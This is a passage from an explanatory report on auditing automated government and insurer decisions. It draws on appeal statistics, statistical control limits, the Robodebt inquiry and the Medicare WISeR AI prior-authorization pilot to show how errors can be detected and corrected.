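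A 95% overturn rate is still remarkably high. HHS OIG concludes that insurers initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it is concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF agrees that the rate raises questions but offers another possible explanation. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and reverse the denial whenever a patient appeals. A reversal would then be weak evidence that the original denial was wrong.

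An organisation can tell these explanations apart by recording why each appeal succeeded. It could use one code for appeals won on evidence already in the file, another for appeals won on new evidence, and a third for cases it conceded without a full review. Reviewers could have caught only the errors in the first group. If most successful appeals depend on new evidence, the organisation should ask for that evidence earlier.

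Appeals can also help to locate a problem. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. HHS OIG questions whether contractors receive enough training and oversight, but the overall overturn rate was 95%, so the problem clearly went beyond one company.

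By examining the requests themselves, the inspectors found another difference, which overturn rates would not have revealed. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. There may be a good reason for some of this gap, and HHS OIG recommends that the government find out whether there is.

Even a successful appeal may come too late to be a full remedy. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital, and reversing the denial does not make up for the days of therapy they missed.

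### Appeals against online platforms

The DSA has produced far more appeal data than any benefit office could. Users first complain to the platform, which reconsiders its decision. If still dissatisfied, they can go to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions are not binding. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives figures for both stages. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) has the newest figures. The body received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026.

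| Who reconsidered | Period | Cases | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (European Commission) | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms that disclosed results (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court bodies (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% |
| Out-of-court bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
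| Appeals Centre Europe, content examined | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content examined | October 2025–September 2026 | Not stated | 74% |

Default rulings probably explain more of the jump from 52% to 85.5% than worse moderation does. If a platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favour without examining the case. In the year to March 2026 it made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. In the other 2,907, it overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times, or 59%. Counting the defaults as overturned would raise the rate to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate.

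Platforms therefore largely control which disputes get a real review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, and the unreviewed ones could be more or less justified. Meta became somewhat more cooperative about suspensions over the following months. But Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two.

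Very few people use out-of-court dispute settlement. By Maynard's count, users submitted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The process is also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, although it has since cut that by about two weeks.

Maynard calls the internal reversal rate the nearest thing to an error rate that platforms report about themselves, but TikTok's figures are a good reason not to use it as one. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users challenged in the second half of 2025, while the trade publication Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions. These figures could both be right if wrongly affected users complained much more often than others. For example, if 2,400 of 100,000 automated decisions were wrong,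 and half of the users wrongly affected complained, along with about 1.4% of the others, TikTok would receive about 2,600 complaints and reverse 1,200, or 46%. But to rely on the 97.6%, an outsider would need to know how TikTok chose the decisions it checked and who checked them.

Reversal rates also vary too much between services to be used as a common standard. In Maynard's figures, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how any ended. The rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of user appeals. But 10% of the total were duplicates, and without those the rate is 47%.

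Users who win a dispute do not always get their post or account back. TikTok told Appeals Centre Europe that it had carried out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer complained. But platforms do not consistently report what they do after a ruling, so Appeals Centre Europe cannot tell how many successful users got their content or accounts back.

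## Acting on what the checks find

Checking decisions is useful only if someone corrects what is wrong. For each finding, an office has to find the cause, name a person who must act, set a deadline and test whether the change worked. It also has to look for other people affected by the same fault.

### From an error to its cause

The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to carry out a root-cause analysis after a failure, which means tracing the symptom step by step to the underlying problem. In the benefit office, the symptom might be that officials keep confirming wrong refusals. Six causes are common, and a different person needs to act on each.

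| Cause | Typical sign | Who has to act | How to test the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many errors involve the same employer or source of records | The team that receives the records | Compare new records with payslips |
| Model | The records are right, but the system misjudges similar cases | The developer | Run old cases with known answers |
| Rule | Checkers keep disagreeing about the same point | The policy or legal team | Have checkers decide disputed cases under the new wording |
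| Interface | Officials seldom open the document that reveals the error | The designer | Give the new screen to half of the officials |
| Workload | Officials miss more errors on busy days | The operations manager | Cut the daily quota in some teams and compare detection rates |
| Training | Experienced officials catch the error and new ones miss it | The training team | Plant new examples of the error |

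When an error has several causes, it usually makes sense to fix the earliest one first. If the office corrects the wage records, officials no longer have to notice the mistakes in them.

The person named must have the power to make the change. A team leader cannot alter software that the office buys from a supplier, so a fault in the model should go to whoever manages the contract. The deadline should depend on the harm. If a fault is stopping people's rent money, the office may have to suspend that part of the system the same day and allow two weeks for the repair. The EDPS checklist recommends giving reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault.

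Someone other than the person responsible for the work should confirm that it is done. In its account of the Robodebt scheme, the Australian Public Service Commission observed that officials raised concerns and sought assurances, but too few checked whether anyone had done what was promised.

A fall in errors after a change does not prove the change worked. Offices tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better anyway. Giving the new screen to a random half of the officials avoids this problem, because both halves work through the same months. The office also needs to check enough decisions. If it checks 400 in the month before the change and 400 in the month after, and the error rate falls from 6% to 3%, the margin of error for that fall is about 2.9 percentage points. Three months of checks before and after would reduce it to about 1.7.

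### Telling a real rise from chance

Monthly results vary even when nothing has changed. An office that checks 400 random decisions a month and usually finds 3% of them wrong will find 12 errors on average, but it might find nine in one month and 16 in the next. The physicist Walter Shewhart worked on this problem in the 1920s, when he was trying to improve the manufacture of telephone equipment. His solution was to set a limit three standard deviations from the usual result and investigate when a result passed it:

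limit = r + 3 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Here r is the usual error rate and n is the number of cases checked. One standard deviation is about 0.85 percentage points, so the limit is about 5.6%, or just over 22 errors in 400 cases. An inquiry therefore starts at 23 errors.

If the true rate stays at 3%, chance alone will produce 23 or more errors in about one month in 380. With a limit of two standard deviations, 19 errors would trigger an alarm, and the office would have a false one about every two and a half years. But an office that tracked ten teams separately would have about four false alarms a year, and managers might stop taking alarms seriously.

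The higher limit also means the office would take longer to detect real problems. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the office would have about a 61% chance of exceeding the limit in the first month and 85% within two months. If the rate rose only to 4%, the chance would be about 6% a month, so the office could easily miss the rise for a year. It can catch smaller rises by also pooling the year's 4,800 cases, for which the limit is 180 errors. At a 4% error rate, the yearly total would exceed that limit about four times in five.

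The office should calculate the usual rate from a period when the system was working normally. It should not recalculate the rate every month, because if the system slowly got worse, the limit would rise along with the errors. The usual rate may still be too high even when errors stay below the limit. At 3%, an office that makes 50,000 decisions a year gets 1,500 of them wrong. Some findings, such as several errors with the same unusual cause, need an immediate inquiry whatever the total number of errors.

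### Finding everyone the fault affected

Suppose checkers examine 1,000 of 50,000 decisions, chosen at random, and find that the same fault made 20 of them wrong. The fault has probably affected about 1,000 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 650 to 1,500. If the office corrects only the 20 cases, about 980 people are left without a remedy. They have the same claim as the 20 whose files happened to be in the sample, so the office has a duty to look for them.

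The office should first stop the fault from affecting new cases. It can then use the decision log to find out when the fault began, and search for cases that show signs of it, such as wages recorded for a month after the job ended. The 20 known cases are a good test of the search. If it finds only 15 of them, it probably misses about a quarter of the people affected, and the office should widen it. A wide search might return 3,000 files, which would take 1,000 hours to check at 20 minutes each. Checking all 50,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours.

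If the records establish what someone is owed, the office should pay without waiting for an application. Many people who never appealed would also not respond to a letter inviting them to request a review. If a fact is missing, the office can ask for that fact alone.

### Targets, fear, blame and biased feedback

Some responses to findings make decisions worse. For example, managers could easily turn the override rate, an indicator in the EDPS checklist, into a target. Suppose a system gets 300 of 10,000 decisions wrong and managers expect reviewers to override 5% of them, or 500. Even reviewers who caught every error would have to change 200 correct decisions to meet the target.

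Official guidance can create the same pressure. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites documents warning that a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more careful and treats the rate at which reviewers reject outputs as a starting point for investigation. An office that wants a target should use the detection rate and the false override rate together.

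Monitoring can also make reviewers afraid to override the system. The Dutch draft attributes the rarity of overrides in Polish job centres to fear of punishment, though lack of time probably contributed. An office can reduce this fear by examining confirmations as closely as overrides, so that agreeing with the system is no longer safer.

Blaming individuals can leave the cause of an error in place. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because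 they chose to introduce the system. A simple way to test whether an official is at fault is to give the same file to ten colleagues. If seven make the same mistake, replacing the official will achieve little.

Retraining a model on complaints, as the EDPS checklist encourages, can skew it because complaints don't represent all wrong decisions equally. In the earlier example of Office 2, foreign nationals received 40% of the wrong refusals but brought only 10% of the successful appeals. A model retrained on those appeals would learn mostly from citizens' cases. The appeals would also include no wrongful approvals, so the model could start approving too often.

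It is safer to use complaints to discover kinds of error and random samples to find out how common they are. If the office instead gave each foreign national's appeal about six times the weight of a citizen's, it would still need a random sample to calculate that weight, and the few foreign nationals who appeal may differ from those who do not. Before releasing the retrained model, the office should test it on a random sample from each group. It should also review its oversight procedures, since the EDPS notes that a change in the system's logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

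### Robodebt: warnings without action

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years despite warnings from its own staff, lawyers and a tribunal. It used simple data matching, not AI. The system took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

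Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while she had no income. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including those for which she had truthfully declared no income. If she could not disprove this, the system raised a debt. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

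A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The table draws on its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
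| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond when the department tried to contact them | A draft briefing for the head of the department went no further |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned her managers, then the head of the department | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | The department did not appeal and continued averaging |
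| Mid-2017 | Consultants had almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies | The head of the department decided that they should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |

Taylor understood the problem early because she worked on the files. In early 2016 she wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (The Mandarin, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it.

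The tribunal heard appeals from people with debts and overturned a number of the debts that were based on averaging. The department followed the tribunal's order in each case but otherwise ignored the rulings, so everyone else with the same kind of debt still had to pay, as if an audit had led to corrections only in the sampled files. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so outsiders could not easily see how many there were. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an Australian minister later referred to at least 424 cases.

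The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the March 2017 ruling. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 each. The branch also did not need to read them all to find this one, because a summary of relevant cases already listed it. She had sent that summary to the department's chief lawyer by May 2017. The Commission recommended setting up a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention and publishing important decisions at this level.

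The public argument about the scheme's accuracy also missed the main problem. About 80% of the initial letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, so critics spoke of a 20% error rate, which the department denied. But the 80% included debts based on averaging, so it did not show how many people owed money. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

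An outside investigation did not stop the scheme either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017, officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false explanation of it. The Ombudsman accepted in a report that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

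The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after legal advice from the Solicitor-General. In 2020 it announced what amounted to a look-back review. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published *Operation Myrtleford*, its investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, responded in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* by calling for a law on automated decisions, nearly three years after the Royal Commission's recommendation.

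### When to stop using a system

More careful review of individual debts could not have made averaging lawful. Green argues that many government algorithms have faults that human oversight cannot repair, and that rules requiring oversight help keep those algorithms in use. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. The rules therefore give officials and the public a false sense of security, while reviewers take the blame for choices made by agency leaders and suppliers.

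One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult the COMPAS reoffending score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would publish evidence that the tool is accurate and fair, and that people can oversee it, based on experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Green would also require monitoring afterwards, because the way people use an algorithm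 can change over time.

The EDPS agrees with much of this. Its 2025 paper supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, and its checklist advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. But the EDPS still calls human oversight an important safeguard and recommends ways to improve and measure it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also sees value in human oversight. Its draft gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud to an algorithm, but that a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. It also warns that focusing on the reviewer can distract from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical.

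These positions are closer than they first appear. Green does not want to hand decisions to algorithms, and he accepts that some designs help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Green would keep a system out of use until there is evidence that oversight works, while an organisation can use the EDPS checklist, a voluntary self-assessment, to improve oversight of a system already in operation.

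If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers correct 70% of its errors without introducing new ones, 3% of decisions are still wrong. Oversight has removed most of the errors, but the organisation would have done more good by buying or building a system that was wrong in only 2% of cases, even with no review.

An office deciding whether to stop a system also has to consider what would replace it. Suppose officials working without the system would get 6% of cases wrong. If the system and its reviewers together get 5% wrong, switching it off would harm more people than it helped, unless the errors made with the system were more serious or fell mainly on one group. If they get 8% wrong, the office should suspend the system while it looks for a fix. But a system that is unlawful or violates fundamental rights should be stopped however accurate it is, as Green and the EDPS agree.

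Robodebt suggests that a written justification would not be enough by itself, since officials misled both Cabinet and the Ombudsman. Public review might have worked better. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full launch, to say that income averaging was inaccurate.

Conditions for stopping a system are also easier to agree on before it launches, because a budget may later depend on it. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission found that the focus on savings meant stopping was never an option.

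## The checks in one programme: AI review of Medicare treatment requests

On 1 January 2026 the US government began a pilot in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments under original Medicare, the public insurance that the government runs directly. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, combines human review with audits, appeals and complaints. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has made many of the pilot's internal records public.

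The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. One company handles each state. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate that the pilot will cover 207,500 patients in its first year.

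### From request to decision

A doctor who plans one of these treatments can send a request to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare's bills. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Either way, the regional contractor must follow the company's decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) therefore concludes that the pilot effectively transfers decision-making authority to the companies.

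In Texas, the company is Cohere Health. Its system reads documents as the doctor submits them and prompts for any that are missing, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. If the AI flags a request, a clinician reviews it. Under the general rule in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, companies should approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

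Clinicians can therefore correct the AI when it would wrongly refuse a treatment, but nobody has to look at a request that it wrongly approves. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), companies also dismiss some requests without any medical review, such as those with an invalid Medicare number, and the doctor has to start again. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

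### What a company earns from a refusal

Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the fee on Medicare's average spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. A company can earn only one fee per patient for a given service. It loses the fee if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and it bears the cost of processing every resubmission.

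A wrongful refusal is therefore unprofitable if the doctor contests it and wins, but the company keeps the fee if the doctor gives up. The quality adjustment is meant to discourage wrongful refusals, but EFF reports that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company that lost 10% could make up for it with about 11% more refusals that stand, leaving aside the cost of reviewing them. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, but only after it finds the errors.

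### Audits and warning letters

CMS promises to audit regularly whether the companies' decisions match Medicare's coverage rules, and the results count towards the companies' quality scores. Its FAQ and payment summary don't state how many decisions it samples or how many of those are approvals and refusals.

EFF has published a CMS guide to the audits and quality measures, but does not mention any audit findings in its list of the released records. According to the Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, the lawmakers asked when CMS would share the findings of its first audit.

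More is known about how CMS dealt with the failures it learned of. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies, in letters that became public on 27 October. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Problem that CMS raised | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
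| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Zyter said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| 17 March | Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None |

CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. CMS acted within weeks, much faster than the officials responsible for Robodebt. But most of the letters concern lateness and paperwork, problems that doctors can see for themselves. CMS questioned whether a company was making the right decisions only in its letter to Virtix.

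The records that EFF released in September give another reason to examine Virtix. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of them, which show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that Virtix refused more than it approved. This doesn't prove that Virtix was too strict, because the mix of treatments and some coverage rules differ between states, and some of the refusals may have been reversed later.

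Ohio's early approval rate would be even harder to interpret. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. While it did so, a high approval rate was not evidence of accurate review.

CMS has also introduced a form of sampling for doctors with good records. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives 6 July as the planned start in Washington, with the other states to follow. A doctor who makes at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved can become exempt from review. The company then checks no more than ten of each exempt doctor's claims a year. If those ten were a random sample and all were correct, up to 26% of the doctor's claims could still be wrong. Pooling the checks on hundreds of exempt doctors would give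 a much better estimate for the group.

Exemptions will also make approval rates harder to compare over time. Suppose a company approves 8,400 of 10,000 requests, including 95% of the 3,000 that come from doctors who later become exempt. Once those doctors are exempt, the company's approval rate falls from 84% to 79%, even though it decides the remaining requests as before.

### Resubmissions, appeals and complaints

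After a refusal, a doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. A formal appeal is much harder to reach, because the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. The appeal figures therefore leave out patients who never get the treatment.

A report by the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell describes a Washington man with severe back pain who was refused an injection on 4 March. After a challenge, it was approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He had tried to pay for the injection himself but was turned away. The report calls the challenge an appeal, but under CMS's rules it was probably a resubmission, since he had not yet had the treatment. If so, an auditor who counted only formal appeals would miss it.

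CMS tells patients with questions about a decision to ask their doctor, and doctors to ask the company. CMS also has a helpdesk. Complaints have already influenced its supervision, since the letter to Virtix cited several from healthcare providers. In the same period, CMS told Zyter that it might lack adequate processes for handling complaints like these.

The September records include responses to a feedback form about Innovaccer. One provider reported that patients were phoning in tears because their procedures had been delayed, and another had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. These responses cannot show how common the delays were, but CMS's internal status reports also record many late decisions, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

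Approval does not always lead to payment. In Arizona, Medicare refused to pay some doctors whose treatments Zyter had approved, because the claims lacked a tracking number that often arrived days later. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports a similar complaint about a claim that Virtix had approved. The companies' logs would record both as approvals.

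### Reading the Texas figures

*CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) summarises early figures for Texas reported by the Washington Post. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first, or about 58%.

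That is far more intervention than in Poland, where counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. But a high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one. The table shows three hypothetical explanations, each using 10,000 requests, that would produce the reported 62% and 84%.

| | Careful review | Poor first stage, random review | Late paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved at first | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
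| Met the rules as first submitted | 2,200 | 3,420 | 0 |
| Met the rules only after new documents arrived | 0 | 0 | 2,200 |
| Approved by physicians | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Wrong refusals left | 0 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Wrong approvals by physicians | 0 | 220 | 0 |

In the first column, physicians find every request that the AI should have approved. In the second, 90% of the requests that the AI held back deserved approval, and physicians who chose at random would still reverse 58% of its decisions. In the third, the doctors requesting treatment had left out documents that the rules require, so neither the AI nor the physicians made a mistake.

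Some evidence supports the paperwork explanation. PYMNTS describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission", and Cohere's chief medical officer expects the rate to rise as doctors learn what documents to send. The 58% also may not be an override rate. Cohere's AI passes flagged requests to a clinician, so some requests that weren't approved at first may have been referred without a recommendation to refuse. In that case, the AI would be sorting easy requests from doubtful ones, and it could do so cautiously without causing wrong refusals, although patients would wait longer.

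To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs each request as first submitted, the AI's exact output, any documents added later and the physician's reasons. Checkers could then decide a random sample of requests twice without seeing the earlier decisions, first from the original file and then from the complete one. If most of the requests that physicians approved met the rules in the original file, the first stage was at fault. If most met them only in the complete file, the added documents explain why the decisions changed. Checking the remaining refusals would show whether the physicians had reviewed them well.

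CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspects they are overused, so a lower approval rate is to be expected in Texas than in Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. Comparing the two rates therefore does not settle the question.

### The dispute over the pilot

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures waste money and can harm patients, for example through bleeding or infection. When it invited companies to apply, it cited an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending. The pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergency care. Doctors who request approval can find out whether Medicare will pay before they treat someone.

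Critics object most strongly to the payment design. In a letter quoted by GAO, the American Medical Association warned of "a clear risk" that companies would refuse necessary care to save money. EFF adds that AI recommendations can influence the clinicians who are supposed to check them. EFF also found a 2025 planning document that discusses adding more urgent services to the programme, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances.

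There is strong evidence of delay. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, cited by Hanson, found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. The evidence about whether the decisions were accurate is much weaker. Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. CMS, for its part, has not shown that the refusals were right.

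The pilot's savings will also be hard to measure. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that CMS changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day the pilot began and expects the change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. Much of any fall in spending in the six states could therefore have happened without AI review.

GAO decided in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect, although the health department had argued that its notice was only guidance. Democrats then tried to repeal the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up their resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding, but it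 stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that leaves the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

### What an outside auditor would still need

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), House Democrats have asked CMS for some of the missing figures: decision times, the numbers of refusals and dismissals, appeal and overturn rates, and the share of refused requests that eventually lead to a paid claim. These figures would show how long patients wait and how often refusals stand, but an auditor would need other measurements to find out whether the clinicians' review works.

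| Measurement | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, the clinician's decision and the time spent on each request | Whether clinicians examine flagged requests or mostly confirm the output |
| Blind re-examination of about 385 random refusals per company | The share of refusals that are wrong, to within three points if it is about 10% |
| A random sample of automatic approvals | How many wrongful approvals the AI makes |
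| Test requests with known answers, some with the AI's output hidden | Whether the output sways clinicians |
| The same files sent to all six companies, for treatments with the same coverage rules | Whether a patient's result depends on which company decides |
| Time from the first request to an approval on which Medicare will pay, including dismissed attempts | The full delay |
| Interviews with patients whose doctors did not resubmit | How many went without treatment they needed |

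CMS could begin with the refusals, because companies must keep the documents supporting their decisions in case of an appeal. The interviews would take more work, since neither the companies' logs nor Medicare's payment records show why a patient stopped seeking treatment.
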